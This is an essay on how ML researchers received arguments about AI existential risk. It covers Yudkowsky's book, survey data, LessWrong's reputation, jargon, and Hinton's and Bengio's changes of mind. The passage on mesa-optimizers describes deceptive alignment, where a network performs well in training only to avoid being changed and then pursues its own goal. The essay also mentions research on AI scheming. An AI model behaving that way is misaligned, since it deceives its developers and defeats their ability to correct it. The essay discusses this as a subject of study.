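Some computer scientists now praise Yudkowsky in public. On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bart Selman, who recalled that the 2009 Asilomar panel treated an intelligence explosion as merely academic, calls the book "masterfully written and groundbreaking". Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had worked on safety at OpenAI, wants everyone who cares about the future to read it and debate its ideas. However, publishers don't print hostile blurbs, and neither man made his name in machine learning. The philosopher Huw Price, who also endorsed the book, considers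 it a strength that Yudkowsky and Soares are outside the industry. He notes that people often dismiss talk of AI risk as advertising, but that the two have nothing to sell except the book.

Tone remained a problem even for sympathetic readers. Transformer's reviewer thought the book should be a wake-up call but found it "a chore to read". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, judged it slightly less condescending than the authors' earlier writing but much less coherent. Yudkowsky expected to put some people off. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that someone eventually has to say what is happening and see how the world responds. Most of the reviewers who complained about style were journalists, and ML researchers might react differently.

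Researchers who work on the problem have tended to object to Yudkowsky's certainty. In 2022 Paul Christiano replied to an earlier list of his reasons for expecting doom. Christiano accepted many of the points, but thought Yudkowsky's confidence went far beyond anything his arguments supported. It is easy to see why from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which suggests breaking the book's thesis into four narrower claims that must all be true. The first is that current techniques can reach superintelligence. Suppose a reader gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. The whole thesis then gets

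0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

or about 41%, which is a terrifying number but a long way from "everyone dies". To be 95% sure of the thesis, the reader would need to be almost 99% sure of each claim. Yudkowsky has an answer to this sort of arithmetic. He thinks that people who split a prediction into steps tend to give each step too low a probability, and forget other routes to the same outcome.

Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster is mixed. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that he once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", though its reviewer grants that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. But in 2022 Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Christiano gave it 8%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.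 This is only modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, since neither had thought it likely.

Other researchers dispute the content directly. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thought the first two parts of the book were the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience. But he wasn't persuaded of its thesis, because the book didn't address counterarguments he considered crucial. In 2023, Quintin Pope, then a PhD student in machine learning, criticized one of Yudkowsky's favorite analogies. Yudkowsky compares training to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who use contraception. Pope replied that evolution could only shape the brain's learning machinery indirectly, through the genome, whereas training adjusts the network itself. If so, contraception is weak evidence about whether training will instill the intended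 goals.

Neither criticism concerns Yudkowsky's schooling. But people who write a detailed reply have already decided that he deserves one, so their reviews are weak evidence about researchers who ignored him. Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, advised readers neither to panic nor to dismiss the book, which suggests that he thought some people were inclined to dismiss it.

### The Harvard audience

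In one study, Soares and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, surveyed the audience before and after a public book event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Soares presented the book's case for about 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

The main question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate averages. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, or about 6 points. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed where they were. The changes depended on how much they had already heard about the arguments:

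| Prior exposure | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to appreciate some of the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models learn about human values from human writing. But a fall of two people could easily be chance. The lack of upward movement isn't very surprising either, since there would still have been about an 8% chance of it if each expert had been as likely to move up as the people who had heard "a great deal". People who already know an argument also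 have less to learn from hearing it again.

The experts may not have been ML researchers. Attendees rated their own exposure to arguments about AI risk after the event, and a well-read person from outside the field could have chosen "expert level". The audience as a whole certainly differed from ML researchers. Its members had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title, and their median estimate was around 50% before Soares spoke, compared with 5% for ML researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

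The study had no comparison group, so the rise could partly reflect people answering the same question twice, or wanting to be agreeable after a talk. The speaker co-wrote both the book and the study. The event is also an imperfect test of self-taught messengers, because Soares has a computer science degree and used to work at Google.

### Self-taught researchers whom the field accepted

Chris Olah also has no university degree, and ML researchers take him very seriously. He left college, wrote unusually clear blog posts about how neural networks work, and got a job at Google Brain, then one of the leading deep learning laboratories. By 2016 he was advising Open Philanthropy on technical matters and had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (MIRI, 2016). He later co-founded Anthropic and did more than almost anyone to establish the study of what individual parts of a neural network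 do.

Readers could check Olah's explanation of a network against the network itself, even though several of his best-known early pieces were blog posts, which ML researchers are supposed to distrust. Jeremy Howard, whose degree is in philosophy, also taught himself machine learning. In 2018 he and Sebastian Ruder showed that a language model trained on general text could, with a little further training, beat specialized systems at classifying documents, and researchers adopted the approach because it worked.

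These careers suggest that Yudkowsky's lack of ML research has hurt him more than his lack of a degree. Many researchers also dismissed Bostrom, who had a doctorate but no ML research. MIRI's experience with logical induction is consistent with this explanation too.

Still, Olah and Howard were chosen as examples because the field accepted them, and plenty of self-taught people with good ideas may never have got an interview at Google. Differences in message confound the comparison more seriously. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase, and Olah has said that making AI safe could be anywhere from easy to impossible. ML researchers who admire his work have never had to decide whether they would believe him if he said that everyone was going to die.

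## Do community ties and forum jargon put researchers off?

Even an ML researcher with a doctorate and a long list of papers can lose credibility if colleagues connect them with LessWrong or effective altruism. Naomi Saphra, who studied the inner workings of language models at Harvard's Kempner Institute, told Transformer that academics regarded people worried about existential risk much as they would someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

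David Krueger gave a more specific explanation in a LessWrong comment. He wrote that the forum had endorsed arguments that depended on unstated assumptions, such as that AIs will be "rational agents", and that ML researchers had concluded its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little but feel confident. A reader objected that the psychology study behind this joke doesn't show that peak. Krueger replied that this hardly mattered, since he was only describing what other people thought.

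If Krueger is right, LessWrong's poor reputation began when ML researchers read some bad arguments there and came to expect less of anything else from the site. They were reacting to the messenger, but not unreasonably. Krueger thought they went too far, because many of the arguments pointed at something important and researchers could make them precise.

Politics may have put researchers off further. In 2022 a LessWrong user who had worked in a large technology company's AI lab recalled that it was a faux pas to bring up the dangers of advanced AI there, even over lunch, because it sounded like an attack on work that everyone cared about. Colleagues might also take the speaker for "one of those LessWrong people" and assume they held objectionable views on diversity. A researcher who agreed with such a person could lose some standing, even if the argument was good.

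Some safety researchers also chose not to engage much with the ML community. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at ML conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write ML papers, and that they were too busy.

### Hadfield-Menell's quarrel with LessWrong

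Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now a professor at MIT, worked on alignment as a graduate student with Stuart Russell. In 2016 they and two colleagues published a theory called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It describes a game in which a person and a robot share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those are. The robot therefore has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction.

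About a decade later, Hadfield-Menell complained on Twitter that LessWrong readers kept seeking him out, at his lab and at conferences, to convince him that this theory didn't solve alignment. He had never said it did, and had meant it as a language for analyzing proposed solutions. He called some of the readers' convictions "pseudo-religious", much as Saphra had, and guessed that at least four in five trained researchers who tried to engage with the community had a similar experience.

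Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that the forum had more than 100 posts on the theory and that Hadfield-Menell had never posted there to correct the misunderstanding. Habryka thought it was sensible for readers to respond to Russell, who was much better known and had made bolder claims for the theory. Lawrence Chan, another former student at Russell's center, partly agreed with both Habryka and Hadfield-Menell. He thought forum users had discussed the theory a lot but not very well, and that most commenters probably hadn't read the paper. But he recalled conference reviewers making a similar mistake, judging later papers on the theory as if they proposed algorithms.

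Most of this quarrel was about how LessWrong treats academics, but Hadfield-Menell also described how academics treat LessWrong's ideas. He recalled that the broader ML community had engaged with his work only shallowly because the paper "dared to cite Bostrom" and took Yudkowsky's ideas seriously. This is unusually direct testimony that an association alone can reduce the attention a paper gets, but it is one author's explanation for a disappointing reception, and NeurIPS had accepted the paper. Hadfield-Menell was also grateful to have met these ideas through Russell, when he was already an experienced researcher, and thought that in another universe he might have been one of LessWrong's most active users.

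### How the community produces its claims

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues' study of the AI safety community, published in *First Monday*, helps explain why an academic might feel recruited. They borrowed the term "epistemic culture" from the sociology of science, meaning the habits and institutions through which a group decides what it knows. They examined four channels that serve different purposes.

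Forums and career advice bring people into the community. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models, and only later realizes how much one community has shaped these decisions. Forecasting puts dates and probabilities on the community's worries. Research papers turn those worries into technical problems, and members discuss the papers on the same forums. Prize competitions pay people to work on questions the community has chosen. In 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

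Other fields also have student groups and prizes, but a newcomer can pass through all four of these channels without meeting anyone who rejects the main assumptions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes the study as an ethnography and infers from it a risk of "epistemic monoculture", in which everyone makes the same mistakes. It also lists shared jargon and close-knit networks among the sources of the community's influence.

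Outsiders sometimes discount evidence for this reason. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had badly wanted to find language and read too much into the animals' behavior. Summerfield and colleagues warned that the papers on scheming came mostly from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that already expected superintelligent AI soon. They also criticized the experiments and, because they took the danger seriously, wanted better ones.

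A reader who distrusts a safety paper because of its author's friends should be at least a little suspicious of Ahmed's study too. She had earlier worked at the AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, according to Princeton CITP, the technology policy center where she presented the work in progress. *First Monday* published the study in a special issue on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what can be said in computer science journals. It is better to judge both papers by their evidence.

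### Gebru's criticism and the replies

Timnit Gebru, an ML researcher who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, is probably the best-known critic of EA's influence on the field. In a 2022 article for *WIRED*, she argued that EA was using its donors' money to push a dangerous version of AI safety, concerned with imaginary machines instead of the people existing systems harm. When the 2023 pause letter appeared, she published a statement against it with three colleagues who had worked with her on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models. They blamed longtermism for distracting people from the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

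In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a fuller argument, in the same issue of *First Monday* as Ahmed's study. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that the movements share members and a hope that technology will create a utopia, and that their ideas descend from twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres concluded that the people racing to build human-level AI and many of those warning about it belong to the same tradition, and that neither group should set the agenda.

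They also made an engineering argument that doesn't depend on ancestry, and Yudkowsky could agree with much of it. Engineers test a product against a description of what it is for. Nobody can write that description for a machine that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can show that it is safe. They concluded that researchers should build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes instead.

Critics of the acronym have mostly objected to the grouping. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that it resembled a conspiracy theory and ignored the long history of left-wing futurism. Ozy Brennan argued in 2024, in *Asterisk*, a magazine with close ties to EA, that it lumps together people who disagree about a great deal. A simpler reply is that Huxley's opinions on eugenics have no bearing on whether a trained network will resist correction, and someone can believe it will without belonging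 to any of the seven movements. But this doesn't address Gebru's complaint about who gets money and attention, which could be justified even if the risk is real.

Gebru's criticism shows that a prominent ML researcher counts a link to EA against a safety argument, but it doesn't show that she rejects the argument because of the link. She also thinks existential risk is the wrong thing to worry about, and would presumably think so no matter who raised it. Many ethics researchers have little contact with the safety community. In a network of more than 6,000 papers from the two fields, researchers mostly stayed within their own field, and the connections between the two fields were fragile. Some ethics researchers may therefore know the safety community mainly through its critics.

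### Does jargon put readers off?

Specialist language could drive ML researchers away even if they had never heard of LessWrong. In 2019, Olivia Bullock and colleagues tested how jargon affected 650 American adults, who read short passages about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Some passages were full of technical terms, while others gave the same information in plain words. Readers found the technical versions harder to process, and that difficulty was associated with more resistance to persuasion, greater perceived risk from the technology and less support for using it. The team reported in a companion paper that defining the terms didn't remove the difficulty.

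These results suggest that jargon could either help or hurt an author trying to persuade people that AI is dangerous, because it made the technology seem more dangerous but also made readers more inclined to argue with the text. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to ML researchers, who read unfamiliar technical terms as part of their job.

In 2021, Alejandro Martínez and Stefano Mammola studied scientists' response to jargon by counting specialist terms in the titles and abstracts of 21,486 papers on caves, a subject that biologists, geologists and archaeologists share. Papers with more jargon received fewer citations. Martínez and Mammola concluded that jargon reduces citations, but a paper's topic could affect both. A paper on an obscure family of cave beetles, for example, will have more jargon and fewer interested readers.

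ML researchers use plenty of jargon themselves, such as "stochastic gradient descent", but alignment terms come from outside ML, and researchers may not know them. Most of Field's respondents, for example, barely knew "instrumental convergence". A reader who does recognize "mesa-optimizer" can also tell which community it comes from, and may discount the argument for that reason.

An experiment could test whether forum jargon puts ML researchers off because they don't understand it or because they associate it with the community. It would give them the same argument in either forum or ML terms, and name either a LessWrong writer or an ML professor as the author. If the forum terms put readers off equally under both names, the problem would mostly be comprehension. If the terms put readers off more under the LessWrong writer's name, association would be part of the problem. No one seems to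 have run this experiment.

### From "mesa-optimizer" to "goal misgeneralization"

One alignment idea moved from the forums to a leading ML conference, where it appeared under a different name. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization* as a preprint and a series of forum posts. They pointed out that training is a search for a network that scores well on some objective, and that the network it finds might itself work by searching for actions that score well on an objective of its own. They called such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, taking "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

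The network has an *inner alignment* problem if its objective differs from the one used to train it. Outer alignment concerns whether the training objective was what people wanted. In the worst case, called deceptive alignment, the network understands that it is in training and performs well only to keep its developers from changing it. After deployment, it pursues its own objective.

The 2019 paper contained no experiments. In 2021 Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and others ran some, including the one with the agent that ignored the moved coin. In another of their games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. During training there were more chests than keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When there were more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use, because it had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves.

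The team first called these "objective robustness" failures. The paper appeared at ICML in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with Krueger as the last author. It described a system that keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Later that year, researchers at DeepMind extended the idea beyond games. They gave the language model Gopher examples in which it asked for the values of unknown variables before working out a sum. Gopher still asked a pointless question when given a sum with no unknowns.

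| | Inner misalignment (2019) | Goal misgeneralization (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system must contain | a learned search with its own objective | nothing in particular |
| How to identify it | examine how the network makes decisions | watch its behavior in a new situation |
| Deception of the developers | the central worst case | possible, but absent from the experiments |
| Evidence offered | conceptual argument | experiments |

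ML researchers gained a definition they could test without first deciding whether a network was "really" searching for anything. They could also measure which changes to training helped. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in only a few percent of the training levels made the failure much less common. But the coin game is not evidence for the most alarming part of the 2019 argument, which was about systems that understand their situation well enough to mislead people.

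Richard Ngo has a different complaint about the new name. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), he points out that "misgeneralization" implies there was a correct generalization for the system to miss. In the original coin levels, "get the coin" and "go to the end" fit the agent's training equally well. The designers preferred the first, but the rewards didn't reflect that preference. ML researchers can reply that a "wrong" generalization is one that differs from what the designers intended, and here they intended the agent to get the coin.

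The new vocabulary and the added experiments came at about the same time, so the idea's success at ICML doesn't show that the new name made it acceptable. ML reviewers like experiments, and a paper that reported the same results as evidence about mesa-optimizers might have done almost as well.

### Rediscovering known methods

Newcomers can also annoy established researchers by giving new names to old work. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside neural networks, and many people in AI safety have taken it up. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the annoyance to a move between fields. Chris Olah coined the term while working on image recognition, where his approach was new because most interpretability research highlighted the pixels that had influenced a decision. In 2021 his group turned to language models, but another community had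 been studying the inner workings of those since at least 2016. That community had held its own workshop since 2018 and had a track at a major conference.

Many of the newcomers didn't know this. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading lists on language models with work from 2021 or 2022. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers often reinvent the older group's methods, rediscover its findings and repeat its debates.

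This can lead to mistakes as well as hurt feelings. In a common technique called *probing*, researchers train a simple program to read some fact, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the network seems to represent that fact. But early researchers found that poorly designed probes could seem to extract more from random numbers than from a trained network, so they developed better controls. Someone who learns about probes from a guide that starts in 2021 may never hear about the problem or the controls, and an older researcher who knows about them has good reason to doubt that person's results.

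According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers answered that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight than earlier methods. Their discoveries include *induction heads*, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this finding excited the older community, but they note that current mechanistic research seldom discusses causes, although causal explanation was supposed to be its distinctive strength.

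They found that people now use "mechanistic" in four ways. Two describe methods. A third covers any work from the newer community, so the label depends on who did the work rather than on what they did. The fourth covers the whole field of interpretability, because many established researchers have adopted the word too. They had reason to, since students want advisers in the subject and funders want people to support. In this case an association with AI safety attracted academics who had been doing similar work for years.

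### The case for a separate vocabulary

Ngo thinks alignment researchers worried too much about what ML researchers would understand, though he had tried harder than most to reach them. He says the main purpose of his ICLR paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, was to express alignment ideas in ML terms. In 2026 he wrote that he had come to value it much less. He now considers it "a significant mistake" that Open Philanthropy and others, including his past self, pushed hard for engagement with ML concepts.

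Ngo argues that ML's concepts left no room for some important ideas. ML researchers expected designers to give a system its goal through a reward function, so even telling an AI what to do in ordinary language didn't fit. *Situational awareness*, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, didn't fit either. People now routinely instruct chatbots in plain English, and researchers routinely test whether models can tell that they are being evaluated. Ngo says the alignment vocabulary described language models better on these points.

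Translating ideas for ML researchers also took a lot of work for little reward. They raised objections that seemed like nitpicking to alignment researchers, and Ngo suspects that some were looking for reasons to reject the ideas because accepting them would have had large implications for their careers. Even when ML researchers accepted an idea, they seldom followed it through. Alignment researchers could also confuse themselves by changing their concepts to suit ML researchers. Ngo would rather have protected new ideas from ML researchers until the ideas were better developed.

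His examples are selective, though. "Situational awareness" proved useful, but a fair test would also count the forum terms that didn't. He admits that ML researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise and better acquainted with existing work, which is what the older interpretability community wanted from the newcomers. He also grants that putting one idea into ML terms, as "out-of-context reasoning", seems to have led to interesting experiments. He considers several terms now popular in the alignment community, including "scheming" and "P(doom)", too vague to think clearly with.

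Ngo is mostly concerned with making intellectual progress, not with winning converts. A private vocabulary could help a small group think and still put off everyone else. But his impression is that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, began to take situational awareness seriously after an outsider, Ajeya Cotra, gave a talk about it there, and that this helped move him toward alignment research. Cotra was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, and her essay had come seventh out of eight with Gates and Burns's readers. Perhaps Sutskever was an unusual listener, or perhaps the idea was good enough that neither her employer nor her terminology mattered.

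### Who complains?

Most of the testimony about LessWrong and EA comes from a handful of people who know the community well. Krueger posts on LessWrong and works on existential risk, Hadfield-Menell does alignment research, and Saphra's specialty is one that safety researchers moved into. They have had far more chances to be annoyed by the community than a researcher in medical imaging, for example. They may also be less hostile than average, because anyone who immediately found the community unbearable would have left without writing to its moderators at length.

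Researchers who aren't put off are even harder to find, because someone who reads a good LessWrong post and cites it has no reason to tell a journalist. Saphra herself called safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, where plenty of students now want to work on it. Either the field's association with these communities has become less of a handicap, or students mind it less than their professors do.

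No survey of ML researchers appears to have asked how a link to EA or LessWrong affects their judgment. Many may have no opinion of either, and so wouldn't hold a link against an author. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 40% of ML researchers have a low opinion of effective altruism, and that learning that an author is a member lowers their agreement by half a point on a five-point scale, while nobody else reacts. Average agreement would fall by only 0.2 points. With answers as varied as Field's, an experimenter would need about 560 readers per label to detect that reliably.

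Asking readers afterward what they thought of EA would make the half-point effect much easier to detect, provided the label didn't change their answers. The test would need about 90 readers per label who dislike EA, which means recruiting about 225 readers per label in all.

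## How much did Turing Award winners change?

Stuart Russell's experience suggests that good credentials were not enough to persuade ML researchers to take AI risk seriously. He was a Berkeley professor who had co-written the textbook from which many of them had learned AI, and he was discussing the danger at a major AI conference in 2013, a year before *Superintelligence* came out. But David Krueger, who had joined the field to take part in the deep learning boom, recalls that the people around him dismissed Russell as a "good old-fashioned AI" researcher, someone who built programs out of symbols and hand-written rules.

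The label was unfair, since Russell had worked for years on probability and learning, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published an early method for inferring someone's goals from their behavior. But deep learning researchers had some reason to discount an eminent outsider's opinion of where neural networks were heading. Other AI researchers had long told them that neural networks were a dead end, and had just been proved wrong.

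So a researcher's prestige seems to be limited to their subfield, though the evidence is one person's memory of his own circle. It also doesn't show whether those researchers would have listened to someone in their own subfield. According to Krueger, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all played down the risk in the mid-2010s. They later shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, and two of them changed their minds in 2023.

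### Before and after

Hinton had never dismissed the danger. In 2015, when he still put human-level AI after 2070, he told Khatchadourian that he feared what governments would do with it, but kept working because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". In May 2023 he told a reporter that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. ABC News reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that he left Google that month to voice his concerns. Hinton said that Google had behaved responsibly, but that he wanted to talk about the dangers without worrying about the effect on the company.

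Hinton spoke against his own interest when he criticized his life's work. But he was 75 and already famous, so he risked much less by speaking out than a PhD student would have.

Bengio described his change of mind that August in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. For most of his career, which began in 1986, he had hardly thought about harmful uses of his research, because the results seemed so far from human abilities. He then worked on AI ethics for several years, supporting rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably look quite different from current systems, which made it hard to design safety measures for it. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but he was content to work on something else.

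By the summer of 2023, he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He had also concluded that nobody knew how to make AI agents controllable, and that he had been contributing to the race to build them.

### What changed their minds

Hinton had been looking for a way to train neural networks that the brain could plausibly use. In an interview mentioned by a commenter on *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, he said he became concerned when he realized that backpropagation, the standard training method, would be better than any method inspired by the brain.

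He also argued that digital systems can share what they learn much faster than people can. Identical copies of a network can train on different data and then pool their adjustments, so each copy benefits from all the data. People have to explain things to each other, and Bengio puts the speed of speech at 39 bits per second. At that speed, reading out a network of a trillion 16-bit numbers would take about 13,000 years, while a 400-gigabit-per-second data center link could copy it in 40 seconds. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since most of those numbers wouldn't be worth communicating, but the gap is still enormous.

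This argument supports the claim that AI could become much more capable than people. It doesn't show that such an AI would want anything harmful, which was the part of the case Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell had worked on.

Bengio's account is more useful for judging the effect of messengers, because he had already heard the case from a good messenger. He read Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before it was published. He says he understood the argument intellectually, but that it didn't change his basic belief that AI research was on a good path. He thought existential risk deserved attention but would matter only in the distant future.

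When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, because it had mastered language and could usually at least appear to reason, which he hadn't expected. GPT-4 was better, apparently without any fundamentally new design. He had been working on a method for teaching networks to reason deliberately, so he could imagine how researchers might close the remaining gap. TIME reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

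A book by Russell, a distinguished computer scientist, had therefore done less to change Bengio's course than a few months of using a chatbot. Russell may still have mattered, since Bengio already knew the argument when he came to believe that AI was close. People are also not very good at explaining why they changed their minds. But Bengio wrote his account within months of changing his, and it fits the simplest explanation, that he had accepted much of Russell's argument but rejected the timing.

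Bengio thought researchers also had an emotional reason to resist. Most people want to see their work as good and find it painful to suspect that it might contribute to a catastrophe, so they look for reassuring arguments. This resembles identity-protective cognition, except that the researcher is protecting a self-image more than a place in a group. Bengio warned that people on both sides, including himself and his new allies, could be biased, and that certainty about doom was no more open-minded than calling the whole idea science fiction.

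### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", along with risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*.

The organizers clearly thought it mattered who signed. Hinton and Bengio were at the top of the list, as DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, and LeCun was absent. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* pointed out that the signatories included Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, Ian Goodfellow and Bengio, who co-wrote the standard deep learning textbook, and Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard reinforcement learning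 textbook. The chief executives of three leading AI companies signed too. People who had dismissed Russell because of his subfield could now find signatories from the subfields they respected.

The sentence was also easy to agree with. It contained no probability, date or mechanism, and no call to stop building anything. A researcher who thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction, already the median estimate among ML researchers in the summer of 2022, could sign it without changing their mind.

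### Did other researchers become more worried?

AI Impacts ran one of its surveys from June to August 2022 and the next in October 2023. In between came ChatGPT, GPT-4, the letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared the answers to questions that both surveys had asked:

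| Question | Summer 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | median 5%, mean 15.7% | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Chance that this happens because people can't control advanced AI | median 10%, mean 20.5% | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Chance that human-level AI turns out "extremely bad" in the long run | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5%, mean 9% |
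| Year by which AI has an even chance of beating people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

The first question is the most direct test, and its mean rose by only half a point. Just 149 people answered it in 2022, compared with 1,321 in 2023, so the comparison is imprecise. The standard error of the difference is

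√(22.1²/149 + 23²/1321) ≈ 1.9 points

where 22.1 and 23 are the standard deviations of the two sets of answers. The true change was therefore probably between a fall of about 3 points and a rise of about 4. A modest effect could have escaped notice, but an average rise of 10 points could not.

On the third question, which more people answered, the mean fell to 9% in 2023. The share of researchers who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38%. This doesn't mean that the warnings backfired, because the mean was also 9% in 2016, so 2022 may have been the unusual year, and respondents in 2023 also rated extremely good outcomes less likely.

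The forecast date for human-level AI did change, moving 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. ML researchers as a group thus revised their timelines as Bengio did, but by less, and without becoming more pessimistic about the outcome. These positions are consistent. If a researcher thinks human-level AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction whenever it arrives, an earlier date makes the problem more urgent but doesn't make extinction more likely. The surveys slightly support this reading, since more respondents in 2023 thought Russell's alignment problem was worth working on today, but no more of them called it very important.

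In the 2023 survey, 55% of respondents also said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. The question left unclear whose concerns it meant, so respondents may have been thinking of fears about robots like those in movies rather than Hinton's concerns.

### Why a rise wouldn't have settled it

Even if the mean had jumped to 30%, the survey could not have shown whether Hinton and Bengio caused the rise. Everyone who took the 2023 survey had also seen the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. These systems had helped change Bengio's mind, and they could have changed other researchers' minds without his influence.

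The lack of a rise in the average is also ambiguous, because some researchers could have become more worried while others became less so. ChatGPT may have worried some by arriving so early and reassured others by mostly doing what people asked. The warnings may have persuaded some readers and irritated others. These effects would have had to cancel out almost exactly, which is possible but seems unlikely.

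A survey could separate the two causes by telling a random half of its respondents what Hinton and Bengio think, just before asking everyone for a probability. Both halves would know about the same AI systems, so any difference between their answers would come from the reminder. That difference would probably understate the laureates' influence, because most ML researchers already know their views.

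### Changing a belief or making it safe to voice

The Center for AI Safety said its *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to help people overcome the fact that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, but didn't say it was trying to change experts' beliefs. The statement was also meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The announcement on LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed hope that the statement would move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without seeming extreme.

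The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how a group's behavior can change suddenly while its members' preferences stay the same. For example, ten researchers in a department might all be worried, but the first will speak up only if someone famous has, the second only if one colleague has, the third only if two have, and so on. Until someone famous speaks, all ten stay silent, and each may think nobody else is worried. Once someone famous does, all ten speak up in turn, although none has become more worried.

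The 2022 survey suggests that ML had many such researchers. According to AI Impacts, 48% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance, though a quarter gave it no chance. They answered before ChatGPT was released and before either laureate publicly warned about AI risk. In the same period, mentioning the danger over lunch could be a faux pas for a researcher at a large technology company.

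Scientific habits could also have kept people quiet. Bengio recalls a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, when Fermi saw about a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought being conservative meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. Two ML researchers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% could disagree in public because they too have different ideas of caution. A statement signed by the field's most respected people may have made Szilard's kind of caution more acceptable.

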